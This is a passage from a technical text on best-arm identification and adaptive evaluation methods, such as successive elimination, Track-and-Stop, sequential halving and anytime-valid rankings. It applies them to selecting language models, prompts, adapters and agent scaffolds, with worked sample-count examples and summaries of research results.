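Suppose again that all the intervals hold. The leader's observed rate is at least that of the best candidate, which is at least $p_1 - c_n$. Candidate $i$'s observed rate is at most $p_i + c_n$. So the leader is ahead by at least $\Delta_i - 2c_n$, and the evaluator drops candidate $i$ once this exceeds $2c_n$. That happens at the latest when $c_n$ falls below $\Delta_i/4$, or

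$$n > \frac{8}{\Delta_i^2}\,\ln\frac{4Kn^2}{\delta}$$

The $n$ inside the logarithm changes little. Solving for $n$ and adding up over the candidates gives a total of order

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\,\ln\frac{K}{\delta\,\Delta_i}$$

which is the hardness measure $H$ with a logarithmic factor inside the sum.

The bound allows for both observed rates to be wrong by the full radius, in the unhelpful direction. Usually they are much closer to the truth. If every observed rate equalled the true one, the evaluator would drop candidate $i$ when $2c_n$ reached $\Delta_i$, which takes about a quarter as many samples. In the running example, the twelve ineffective candidates would leave after about 2,000 samples each and the three 75% candidates after about 21,700. The total is roughly 111,000, against 347,000 if all 16 stayed to the end. (The worst case that the proof allows for is about 494,000.)

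That is a lot of samples for a problem where 6,400 give the right answer 89% of the time. When the evaluator finally drops the 75% candidates, the leader is 12.5 standard errors ahead. Most of this caution comes from checking after every round. At 21,700 samples the logarithm in the radius is 27.1, and the $n^2$ term contributes 20.0 of it. The simple radius allows for a new chance of error in each round, although one more score barely changes an average of 21,700.

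Howard and colleagues avoid most of that cost by grouping the rounds into stretches that grow geometrically and bounding each stretch as a whole. For scores between 0 and 1, one of their boundaries gives the radius

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\ln(10.4K/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here the term that accounts for repeated checking is $\ln\ln(2n)$, which is only 2.4 at 21,700 samples. The proof above still holds without changes. The procedure now eliminates the ineffective candidates after about 1,000 samples and the close rivals after 9,400, for a total of about 50,000.

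With either radius, the four strongest candidates take more than three-quarters of the samples, as the $1/\Delta^2$ scaling suggests. Replacing one of the 75% candidates with one at 79% would require far more samples. Under the simple radius, the evaluator would need about 680,000 samples of each of the top two to tell them apart. If two candidates tied for first, the test would probably never end.

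### Races

*Hoeffding Races* (Maron and Moore, 1993) describes an earlier, closely related method for choosing among machine-learning models by their error on a test set. The method tests all the surviving models on one test point after another, in random order. It drops a model once Hoeffding's inequality implies, at a chosen confidence level, that the model's error is higher than that of the current best. The race ends when one model is left or the test points run out. If the points run out first, the remaining models' errors are too close for this test set to separate at that confidence level.

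*A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (Birattari and colleagues, 2002) presents F-race, a method for tuning the settings of optimization programs. Each round runs every surviving setting on a new problem and ranks the results. If a Friedman test shows that average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, F-race drops the settings that rank significantly below the best. Ranking within each problem removes the effect of differences in difficulty, as does running two models on the same prompts.

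F-race usually drops candidates much sooner than successive elimination, but it tests at the same significance level after every problem without correcting for repeated testing. Its false-alarm rate therefore grows as Robbins described, and the final choice has no overall guarantee. Ranks can also mislead a safety evaluator. If graders score responses from 1 to 10, an intervention that is slightly better on most prompts and disastrous on a few can have the best average rank but a poor average score.

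### Sampling only the contested candidates

Successive elimination samples all surviving candidates equally, even when one is nearly eliminated. LUCB, which Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues introduced in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (2012), takes only two samples per round, one from the leader and one from its strongest challenger, the candidate with the highest upper bound among the rest. The test stops when the leader's lower bound passes the challenger's upper bound.

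The leader gets half of all the samples, which makes its interval narrow, so LUCB can rule out each rival with a wider interval. In the running example, with the simple radius and observed rates equal to the true ones, LUCB takes about 44,700 samples of the best candidate, 12,600 of each 75% candidate and 570 of each ineffective one. The total is about 89,000, a fifth less than successive elimination takes.

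*lil' UCB* (Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues, 2014) always samples the candidate with the highest upper bound, and stops when one candidate has received more samples than a set multiple of all the others combined. Its name refers to the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays over an endless series of checks. Up to constants, its cost is

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\ln\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\right)$$

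The number of candidates no longer appears inside the logarithm. With 16 candidates that saves little, but with hundreds it would matter more.

### The fewest samples any procedure could use

Garivier and Kaufmann, in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016), worked out how far such improvements could go. They start from the requirement that a fixed-confidence procedure be right whatever the true pass rates are. A procedure that works for the rates in the running example must also work if the best candidate and one of the 75% candidates instead both have rates near 78%, with the former 75% candidate slightly ahead. The right answer differs between these two cases, so the evaluator needs enough data to tell them apart.

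One sample of a candidate with true rate $p$ supplies, on average, this much log evidence against the rate $m$:

$$d(p,m) = p\ln\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

Let $w_i$ be the share of samples that goes to candidate $i$. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that any procedure with error probability at most $\delta$ uses, on average, at least

$$E[\tau] \ge T^*\left[\delta\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right]$$

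samples, where

$$\frac{1}{T^*} = \max_{w}\;\min_{i \ne 1}\;\min_{m}\;\bigl[\,w_1\,d(p_1,m) + w_i\,d(p_i,m)\,\bigr]$$

For each rival, the inner minimum over $m$ finds the scenario that is hardest to rule out, where both candidates have the same rate $m$. The minimum over $i$ picks the rival that is hardest to exclude. The evaluator chooses the shares $w$ to maximize this smallest amount of evidence.

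In the running example, $T^*$ is about 1,240 and the bracket is 2.65 when $\delta$ is 5%, so no procedure with this guarantee can average fewer than about 3,300 samples. The ideal allocation gives 31% of the samples to the best candidate, 17% to each 75% candidate and 1.4% to each ineffective one.

The evaluator can't use these shares directly because they depend on the true rates. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, *Track-and-Stop*, estimates the rates from the samples so far, computes the ideal shares for those estimates, and samples whichever candidate is furthest behind its share. It also forces occasional samples of every candidate, so that poor early results don't permanently exclude a good one. It stops when a likelihood ratio test favours the leader over every other candidate. As $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, the average number of samples divided by $\ln(1/\delta)$ approaches $T^*$,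 the smallest value the lower bound allows.

At ordinary error rates, the match with the lower bound is looser. For pass/fail scores, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that it is safe to stop when the log likelihood ratio reaches $\ln(2t(K-1)/\delta)$, where $t$ is the total number of samples. In the running example, this rule takes about 20,200 samples, six times the lower bound.

Much of the advantage over successive elimination comes from the test rather than the allocation. An evaluator can still sample the survivors equally and drop a candidate when the same likelihood ratio test favours the leader over it. This removes the ineffective candidates after about 540 samples and the close rivals after 4,600, for a total of about 25,000. The test needs fewer samples because it compares two candidates directly and accounts for the actual variance of their scores, whereas the intervals assume the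 largest possible variance and must not overlap. *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022) proves that, with the same sampling rule and threshold, elimination never stops later than the ordinary likelihood ratio rule. The ordinary rule needs strong evidence against all the rivals at the same time, whereas elimination keeps a rival out even if the evidence against it later weakens.

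This table gives the number of samples per candidate in the running example if observed rates equal true rates and Track-and-Stop follows the ideal sampling shares from the start. Real runs will vary around these figures.

| Procedure | Each 65% candidate | Each 75% candidate | The 80% candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, simple radius | 21,700 | 21,700 | 21,700 | 347,000 |
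| Successive elimination, simple radius | 2,000 | 21,700 | 21,700 | 111,000 |
| LUCB, simple radius | 570 | 12,600 | 44,700 | 89,000 |
| Successive elimination, Howard and colleagues' radius | 1,000 | 9,400 | 9,400 | 50,000 |
| Successive elimination, likelihood ratio test | 540 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 25,000 |
| Track-and-Stop | 280 | 3,500 | 6,300 | 20,200 |
| Lower bound | 46 | 570 | 1,000 | 3,300 |

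For most evaluators, successive elimination with a good test is more practical than Track-and-Stop. It takes about a quarter more samples here, but it is easier to program and lets the evaluator run every surviving model on the same batch of prompts.

### Accepting a near-tie

Most of the samples go towards separating candidates that a developer might be equally happy to use. If any candidate within $\varepsilon$ of the best will do, the evaluator can stop as soon as every other surviving candidate's upper bound is at most $\varepsilon$ above the leader's lower bound. If the intervals contain the true rates, no candidate's true rate then exceeds the leader's by more than $\varepsilon$.

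The savings in the running example are large:

| Tolerance | Total, simple radius | Total, Howard and colleagues' radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 points | 66,000 | 31,000 |
| 5 points | 43,000 | 21,000 |
| 10 points | 32,000 | 16,000 |

A tolerance also limits the number of samples needed when candidates tie. If the three runners-up were also at 80%, a test without a tolerance would have no winner to find. With a tolerance of five points and Howard and colleagues' radius, the test would stop after about 9,400 samples of each of the four candidates.

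The evaluator doesn't have to fix the tolerance beforehand. Since all the intervals hold at once with 95% probability, the evaluator can stop at any time and report how far the leader could be from the best. In the running example, with the simple radius, the leader is at most 2.2 points below the best after 10,000 samples of each of the four strong candidates. A developer can then decide whether a gain of at most 2.2 points is worth another 47,000 samples.

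Near-ties become more common as the number of candidates grows, so it is useful to know how the cost of a near-best choice scales. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that a number of samples proportional to $(K/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ is enough, which matches an earlier lower bound up to a constant. Hassidim (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, found the constant for large $K$. The cost approaches

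$$\frac{K}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

as long as $\delta$ is at least $1/K$, and no elimination algorithm can do arbitrarily better in the worst case. At 5% error and a five-point tolerance, this is about 600 samples per candidate.

By Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator also needs 600 samples to be 95% sure that a single candidate's observed rate is not five points too high. So with enough candidates, finding a near-best one takes no more samples per candidate than measuring each separately, with no correction for the number of candidates. But this is the worst case. When most candidates are far behind, an algorithm that adapts to the gaps can use far fewer samples on them.

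### Rankings that stay valid as results arrive

Developers often want to know more than which candidate is best, such as which three are best or which interventions are clearly better than which others. Three systems from 2026 extend anytime-valid testing to rankings of language models, and they handle different kinds of data.

SERPANT, the method in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, ranks models by human preference. A judge sees two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. SERPANT runs an e-process for each comparison and chooses the next pair as in a tournament, focusing on models that are hard to separate. It controls the family-wise error rate, here the probability of ever making any false ranking claim, however often the evaluator checks the results. Stopping early reduces the amount of human annotation needed.

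SERPANT, described in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), corrects for the number of comparisons by dividing the error probability equally among all ordered pairs of models. With 16 models there are 240 ordered pairs, so each e-process has to reach 4,800 instead of 20. Because evidence grows exponentially, the higher threshold requires less than three times as many items. A paired comparison that grows at its average rate and reaches 20 after 115 items would reach 4,800 after about 324.

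Khosravi and Huo's own method applies to benchmarks where every model answers the same items in the same random order. For each ordered pair, an imaginary gambler bets that the first model is better than the second. The method then considers every possible ordering of the models, with ties allowed. If an ordering puts A above B and B above C, it is incompatible with B beating A, C beating B or C beating A. If that ordering is right, the three gamblers who bet on those claims are unlikely to win much. The method discards the ordering once their average fortune reaches 20, and reports whatever the remaining orderings agree on.

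The method averages the fortunes instead of multiplying them because all the models answer the same items, so their results are related in unknown ways. An average of e-processes on the same items is still an e-process under any such dependence, but a product may not be. With 95% probability, the method never discards the true ordering, in which case every rank it reports is correct at every look. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, so for larger sets the method uses integer programming or a conservative shortcut that still certifies everything SERPANT's correction would on the same evidence.

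In a simulation with six equally good models, a nominal error rate of 5% and 200 looks at the data, two standard methods for computing rank intervals produced at least one false statement in 30% and 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for Khosravi and Huo's method. With a single planned look, both standard methods stayed within 5%, so the excess errors came from repeated checking.

The guarantee holds even if the evaluator retires models at any time, using any rule based on the scores so far. To test the savings, Khosravi and Huo replayed stored results for 395 models from a public leaderboard. Deciding whether each model belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation on the knowledge benchmark MMLU. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%. The percentage is lower for all 395 models because most of them are far from the top three, but that run still used about four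 times as many samples in total.

Retiring models one at a time accounts for much of the saving. In a simulation, this used 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all the models had to stop together. But some benchmarks separate strong models poorly. Halfway through MMLU, the method had certified half of the true differences among the top twenty models. Halfway through two smaller benchmarks, it had certified 2% on WinoGrande and none on ARC-Challenge.

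The third system, BB-EDGE, deals with variation between runs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, point out that a model's score on a fixed benchmark changes from run to run, because the model samples its answers and an AI judge may grade the same answer differently. BB-EDGE runs the whole benchmark repeatedly and tests which model has the higher expected score. The evaluator can check the results after each complete run, and the family-wise error rate across all pairs of models stays within 5%. The evaluator can also require a minimum margin between two models' expected scores.

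The main difficulty is that one model may be better on some items and worse on others. Suppose a benchmark has two equal halves, and model A is ten points better than B on the first and ten points worse on the second, so their averages are equal. A gambler who staked twice as much on A in the first half as in the second would expect to profit, and would wrongly conclude that A was better overall. BB-EDGE prevents this by making stakes proportional to each part's weight in the benchmark. Gao and colleagues prove that, in their construction, no other division of the stakes removes the expected profit in every such case.

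Gao and colleagues tested ten open models on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. BB-EDGE settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs. The next fastest method with the same guarantee took six runs, or 79,140 queries, so BB-EDGE saved two-thirds of them. That method was a variant of BB-EDGE built for comparison, with a cruder allowance for variance, so the figure reflects the benefit of a better variance estimate, not the saving over a conventional evaluation. BB-EDGE also keeps running every model on every item, even models whose position is already clear. Three closely matched models were still unresolved after 20 runs.

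Gao and colleagues also adapted SERPANT to this setting and found that it produced false claims when items favoured different models or when turns in the same dialogue were related. SERPANT's guarantee assumes independent comparisons, so it did not apply in this experiment. An evaluator could easily make the mistake of applying a sound procedure to data it was not designed for.

### Elimination on small benchmarks

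*AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that includes a form of successive elimination. The package uses it to choose which language model should fill each role in an AI agent, such as planning a search or answering the question. Each combination of models is a candidate. In each round, the package evaluates the remaining candidates on a batch of test questions and drops any whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.

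Hua and colleagues compared this with running every combination on every question, averaging over 50 repetitions:

| Benchmark | Combinations | Evaluations, full run | Evaluations, elimination | Cost saved | Best accuracy | Accuracy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 1,782 | 666 | 24% | 74.75% | 74.10% |
| BFCL (tool use) | 9 | 1,800 | 912 | 12% | 70.00% | 69.37% |
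| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 81 | 16,168 | 4,283 | 67% | 74.27% | 73.19% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 81 | 14,961 | 3,356 | 58% | 98.84% | 98.83% |

On average, elimination chose a combination within about one point of the best. It reduced cost less than it reduced the number of evaluations, because the strongest models tend to survive longest and are often the most expensive. On BFCL it cut the number of evaluations by half but the cost by only 12%. Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for first place, accounted for 71% of the cost of the full run.

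Hua and colleagues give no error guarantee for their elimination rule, and one would be hard to get on a benchmark as small as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. If those questions are a sample from a larger population, the simple radius for nine candidates at 5% error is still 21 points after all 198, so a model would have to trail by 42 points before the evaluator could drop it. The weakest model trailed the best by 40. The package's intervals must be much narrower than these to have eliminated anything there. Its good results are evidence about four benchmarks and don't bound the chance of error.

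## Sequential halving: finding the best candidate on a fixed budget

In the running example, even the version of successive elimination with a likelihood ratio test needs about 25,000 graded responses, so a developer with a budget of 6,400 can't finish it. They can still eliminate candidates early if they stop requiring strong evidence for each elimination. Fixed-budget methods drop the lowest scorers at set points, however small the difference in scores.

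### Successive rejects

Audibert and colleagues proposed successive rejects, which drops one candidate at a time. With $K$ candidates and a budget of $T$ samples, it runs for $K-1$ phases. By the end of phase $k$, every survivor has

$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{T-K}{\overline{\log}(K)\,(K+1-k)} \right\rceil, \qquad \overline{\log}(K) = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i$$

samples in total, and the survivor with the lowest observed pass rate leaves. The factor $K+1-k$ is the number of survivors in that phase, so each one's sample count grows as the field shrinks. The constant $\overline{\log}(K)$ makes the total come out at $T$.

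With 16 candidates and 6,400 samples, the constant is 2.88. The method drops the first candidate when all 16 have 139 samples each, and the second when the remaining 15 have 148 each. The last four reach 555 samples each, and the two finalists reach 1,109 each. Under a normal approximation, this method picks the wrong candidate roughly 1% of the time in the running example, compared with 11% for equal sampling.

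The error bound has a short proof. The procedure drops the best candidate at the end of phase $k$ only if that candidate has the lowest score of the $K+1-k$ survivors. Only $k-1$ candidates have left by then, so at least one of the $k$ weakest is still present and has scored at least as high as the best. Each of those $k$ has a gap of at least $\Delta_{(K+1-k)}$, where $\Delta_{(i)}$ is the gap of the candidate with the $i$-th highest true rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, any one of them catches the best with probability at most $e^{-n_k\Delta_{(K+1-k)}^2}$. Adding up over the $k$ weakest candidates and over all the phases gives

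$$P(\text{error}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} k\,e^{-n_k \Delta_{(K+1-k)}^2} \le \frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{T-K}{\overline{\log}(K)\,H_2}\right)$$

where

$$H_2 = \max_{i \ge 2}\; \frac{i}{\Delta_{(i)}^2}$$

$H_2$, like $H$, measures difficulty, but it is based only on the hardest stage of elimination. When $i$ candidates are left, each has had samples in proportion to $1/i$, and the weakest may trail the best by as little as $\Delta_{(i)}$. In the running example, $i/\Delta_{(i)}^2$ is largest at $i = 4$, where it equals $4/0.05^2 = 1{,}600$. $H$ is at least $H_2$ and at most $\ln(2K)$ times $H_2$.

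### Halving the field

Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced sequential halving in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013). Many later papers call it successive halving. It drops half the field at a time:

1. Divide the budget equally among $\log_2 K$ rounds.
2. In each round, divide that round's samples equally among the survivors.
3. Drop the lower-scoring half and go on to the next round, until one candidate is left.

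The running example therefore has four rounds of 1,600 samples each. The last column gives the chance that each round eliminates the best candidate.

| Round | Candidates | Samples each | Best candidate leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 800 | 0.8% |

The total risk is about 3%. Equal sampling would need nearly 12,000 samples to do as well. Most of the risk is in round 3, where the best candidate is usually compared with all three 75% candidates and is eliminated if two of them outscore it.

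These figures assume that each round discards the samples from earlier rounds, as in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023). Discarding them simplifies the proof, because the new scores are independent of the earlier eliminations, but it wastes data. If the evaluator keeps every sample, the survivors have 100, 300, 700 and finally 1,500 samples each, and the error probability falls to roughly half a percent.

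Halving helps even when, judging by $H$, there are no samples to save. If all fifteen rivals were at 75%, equal sampling would pick the wrong candidate about 29% of the time, while halving with fresh samples each round would do so about 19% of the time. The rivals are equally hard to eliminate, but the best candidate still tends to survive and receive extra samples.

To bound halving's error, suppose $m$ candidates remain, so that each gets $T/(m\log_2 K)$ samples in the round. If the best one leaves, at least $m/2$ others have caught it. Fewer than $m/4$ of those can belong to the top quarter of survivors by true rate, so more than $m/4$ come from the remaining three-quarters. By the definition of $H_2$, each candidate in that lower group has a squared gap of at least $m/(4H_2)$, and therefore catches the best with probability at most $e^{-T/(4H_2\log_2 K)}$. The expected number that do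 so is at most $3m/4$ times this. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$) then limits the chance that $m/4$ of them do so to three times the same probability. The final round needs only one comparison. Over all rounds,

$$P(\text{error}) \le 3\log_2 K\,\exp\left(-\frac{T}{4 H_2 \log_2 K}\right)$$

Karnin and colleagues state the bound with 8 in place of 4.

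### A name without a certificate

With 6,400 samples in the running example, the bound on the error probability is 30 for successive rejects and 9.3 for halving. A probability can't exceed 1, so neither bound rules out any error probability. Successive rejects would need about 36,000 samples to bring its bound down to 5%, and halving would need about 140,000. The bounds prove that the error probability shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, but they are poor guides to its size.

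An evaluator can't compute these error bounds, because $H_2$ depends on the unknown gaps between the candidates' true rates. If the best candidate's true rate were 77% instead of 80%, halving would return the wrong candidate about 33% of the time instead of about 3%. The evaluator would see four rounds and a winner in either case, with no stated error probability to tell the two cases apart.

A guarantee that doesn't depend on the gaps is possible if the evaluator accepts a near-best candidate. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) proves that the chance of halving returning a candidate more than $\varepsilon$ below the best is at most

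$$3\log_2 K\,\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{32}\cdot\frac{T}{K\log_2 K}\right)$$

The evaluator can compute this bound before taking any samples, but for 16 candidates and 6,400 samples it is below 1 only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 89 percentage points.

If the two finalists each get 800 fresh samples in the last round, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends about 4.1 points either side of the estimate. The interval is valid because the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. It applies only to that pair, so it doesn't show whether a better candidate was eliminated in round 3. An evaluator who has to defend the choice against all the rejected candidates needs certified elimination, which takes more samples.

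### Limits on any fixed-budget method

Could a cleverer timetable remove the logarithm of $K$ from these exponents? Researchers long expected so, since fixed-confidence procedures manage without it when $\delta$ is small. Carpentier and Locatelli disproved this in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*. They showed that for any strategy there is at least one problem on which the error probability is at least of order

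$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,T}{H\log K}\right)$$

for a constant $c$.

The proof compares a base problem with $K-1$ variants, each of which changes one candidate's pass rate. In the base problem, candidate 1 has a pass rate of $1/2$ and every other candidate $i$ has a pass rate of $1/2 - d_i$. Problem $i$ raises candidate $i$'s pass rate to $1/2 + d_i$, which makes it the best. An evaluator who gives candidate $i$ $t_i$ samples will confuse problem $i$ with the base problem with probability of order $e^{-c\,t_i d_i^2}$, where $c$ is a constant.

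Let $H_i$ be the hardness of problem $i$. If the gaps are evenly spaced, the quantities $1/(d_i^2 H_i)$ add up to about $\log K$. The $t_i$ add up to $T$, so at least one candidate gets no more than $T/(d_i^2 H_i \log K)$ samples, and substituting this into the exponent gives the bound. The logarithm appears because an evaluator who doesn't know which problem they face has to spread the budget over all of them.

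Successive rejects matches this bound up to constants on the hardest problems, where many candidates are close behind the best. The result doesn't help in planning a particular evaluation, because the constant in Carpentier and Locatelli's exponent is 400, and with 16 candidates the theorem starts to apply at about 145,000 samples.

Knowing $H$ would remove the logarithm. Audibert and colleagues also proposed a policy, now known as UCB-E, that chooses samples the way lil' UCB does but uses $H$ to set the width of its bounds. The evaluator has to guess the value of $H$.

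Qin asked in *Open Problem: Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2022) what the fixed-budget counterpart of Garivier and Kaufmann's $T^*$ would be. The answers since then have been mostly negative. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) cites three papers proving that no single algorithm can attain the natural lower bound on every problem. In one of them, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere show that, with two pass/fail candidates, any algorithm that beats equal sampling on some problem must do worse than equal sampling on another.

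*Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* presents CR, a method that can drop a candidate in any round once the observed gaps are large enough, instead of waiting for the end of a phase. CR's error bound is provably lower than the best one known for successive rejects.

### More candidates or more samples each

Halving takes the list of candidates as given. A developer who can generate more has to decide how many to test. Imagine an endless supply of interventions in which, as in the running example, one in sixteen raises the pass rate to 80%. Sixteen random draws include at least one of these with probability 64%, and 64 draws with probability 98%. But 6,400 samples spread over 64 candidates allow only about 17 each in the first of six rounds, and any given 80% candidate then has about a 10% chance of falling in the lower half. (This ignores the cost of training each candidate.)

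Testing 64 looks worthwhile here because the pool would contain about four 80% candidates, so losing one wouldn't matter much. A smaller pool with more samples per candidate would be better if most interventions worked and differed by only a few points, but the developer doesn't know which situation they are in.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues dealt with this in *Hyperband* (2018) by running halving several times with different starting numbers. In one of their schedules, the first run starts 81 configurations with one unit of resource each, keeps the best third, triples the resource per survivor, and repeats this until one configuration has had 81 units. Other runs start with fewer configurations and more resource for each, and the last gives five configurations 81 units each. All five runs have about the same budget, so the developer uses at most about five times as much resource as someone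 who knew which run to choose.

Hyperband was designed for tuning training settings, where a unit of budget is a stretch of training. A configuration that learns slowly can look bad after one unit and turn out best after 81. Benchmark samples of a finished model don't have that problem, because a score from 17 responses is very noisy but equals the true rate on average.

A larger pool also shrinks the first round's share of the budget. Standard halving gives that round $1/\log_2 K$ of the total, or a tenth for 1,024 candidates. *Box Thirding* (2026) restates halving with an adjustable schedule. If the samples per survivor less than double each round, the first round keeps a fixed share of the budget however large the pool is. This protects good candidates in the early rounds but leaves fewer samples for the final comparisons.

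### Prompts, adapters and scaffolds

Language-model researchers first used these methods to choose prompts and models. In 2024, Shi, Yang and colleagues introduced TRIPLE, which treats each prompt as an arm. The same year, *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, by Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, applied UCB-E to selecting a model or prompt. More recent work covers larger pools and searches in which an AI writes the candidates.

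*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) matches tasks with adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize a model. The main pool held 48 adapters, one trained for each of 48 tasks, with at most 200 validation examples per task. The researchers compared halving with equal sampling on Llama 2 7B, repeating the test at each budget 100 times with different random examples. Halving came very close to peak performance with less than half the budget that equal sampling needed.

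That is probably a favourable case, because an adapter trained for translation is likely to be far behind on a logic task and easy to drop. Saving evaluations matters more for the second pool of 1,567 public adapters, where testing every adapter on 200 examples for each of 48 tasks would take 15 million evaluations.

A harder case arises when scores also guide the search for new candidates. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* In their searches, one language model repeatedly rewrote a scaffold, the program that coordinates another model's calls and tools. Each search made 80 proposals. The researchers ran two search frameworks on four benchmarks, three times per combination, and scored the chosen scaffold on held-out items. The table gives average scores and the amount of evaluation used, as a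 share of what testing every proposal on all 300 search items would require.

| Evaluation plan | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, return the last scaffold | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |
| Halving after a search without scores | 0.678 | 22% | 0.640 | 23% |
| Random half of the items for every proposal | 0.691 | 42% | 0.689 | 49% |
| All items for every proposal | 0.697 | 84% | 0.709 | 99% |
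| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 44% | 0.723 | 46% |

Halving on its own did worse than testing every proposal on a random half of the items, though it used only about half the budget. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the halving runs gave the proposing model no scores to learn from. Halving can only choose among the candidates that exist when it starts, so if nothing steers the search towards good scaffolds, choosing well at the end makes up only part of the loss.

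EvalAlloc, Luo and colleagues' own method, spends evaluations on both. It tests the first ten proposals on all 300 items and uses the results to find the items on which scaffolds differ most. It then tests each later proposal on 60 items, 54 of which are the same for every later proposal. When the search ends, EvalAlloc runs four rounds of halving, which bring each remaining candidate's total to 30, 60, 120 and then 300 items and reduce the field to 30, 15, 8 and then one. It reuses every earlier result, so it runs only the items a candidate hasn't yet seen. Skipping the halving and choosing by search scores alone lowered the average ShinkaEvolve score by 0.017 and cut the cost from 44% to 27%.

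EvalAlloc clearly saves evaluations, but it is less clear that it scores higher than full evaluation. Its lead is 0.011 in one framework and 0.014 in the other, while the standard deviation between runs reached 0.085 on one benchmark. The saving is also smaller when measured in tokens. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used an average of 52% of the evaluations and 65% of the tokens that full evaluation used across the four benchmarks, because better scaffolds tend to use more tokens per item.

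Luo and colleagues also replayed fully evaluated runs to find out how the choice of items affects comparisons between scaffolds whose full scores were within three points of each other. The estimated scores put 63% of these pairs in the right order when each scaffold had its own random set of 60 items, 65% when all scaffolds shared one random set, and 73% when they shared one set of informative items.

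If a search has a current best version, or incumbent, a race can include it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* to improve the harness of coding agents, meaning the instructions, tools and control flow around the model. In each round of their method, Successive Scale Racing, an AI writes four modified versions. These and the incumbent attempt the same 20 tasks, twice each. The method then drops the two weakest new versions, and the rest attempt 20 more tasks. The best new version replaces the incumbent if it scores higher by any amount.

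To measure the saving, Liu and colleagues used a matrix of results for 12 new harnesses on 160 tasks. With 40% of the full evaluation budget, racing chose a harness that scored 65.3% on the whole matrix, against 65.7% for the highest scorer, and it outperformed equal sampling at every budget they tried. This is evidence that racing reproduces the choice from a full evaluation, but not that either choice is truly the best harness, because a score on 160 tasks has a standard error of several points. The audit also covers only one set of candidates, replayed in three task orders.

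Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for mistaken eliminations by adding up how much true performance each elimination could lose, rather than requiring the best candidate to survive. They also bound how far a new harness can fall below the incumbent it replaces. With the settings for their main coding benchmark, that bound is 41 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if the training tasks in the race were perfectly representative. Their method's whole gain on that benchmark, with GPT 5.5, was eight points. The guarantee is sound, but 40 tasks are far too few for it to give useful protection.

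### Where equal sampling holds up

In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) compared many allocation rules by replaying the same human ratings from 37 machine-translation contests, which averaged 15 systems and 570 items each. They measured how well the ranking from a partial evaluation agreed with the ranking from all the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first column gives most of the weight to the top places, the second counts all places equally, and the third concentrates on the top three. Each figure is an average over all budgets.

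| Rule | Top-weighted | All places | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Halving | 0.937 | 0.834 | 0.898 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.923 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.922 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| Dropping the worst after a significance test | 0.931 | 0.898 | 0.913 |
| Sampling in proportion to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.926 |

Halving beats equal sampling only on the top-weighted measure. It stops testing half the systems almost immediately, so their order stays close to random, and it can drop the third-best system before that system's rank is clear. Thompson sampling, which picks the next system according to the current probability that it is best, does worse than equal sampling on all three measures. Bubeck and colleagues' warning about reward-seeking rules applies to it.

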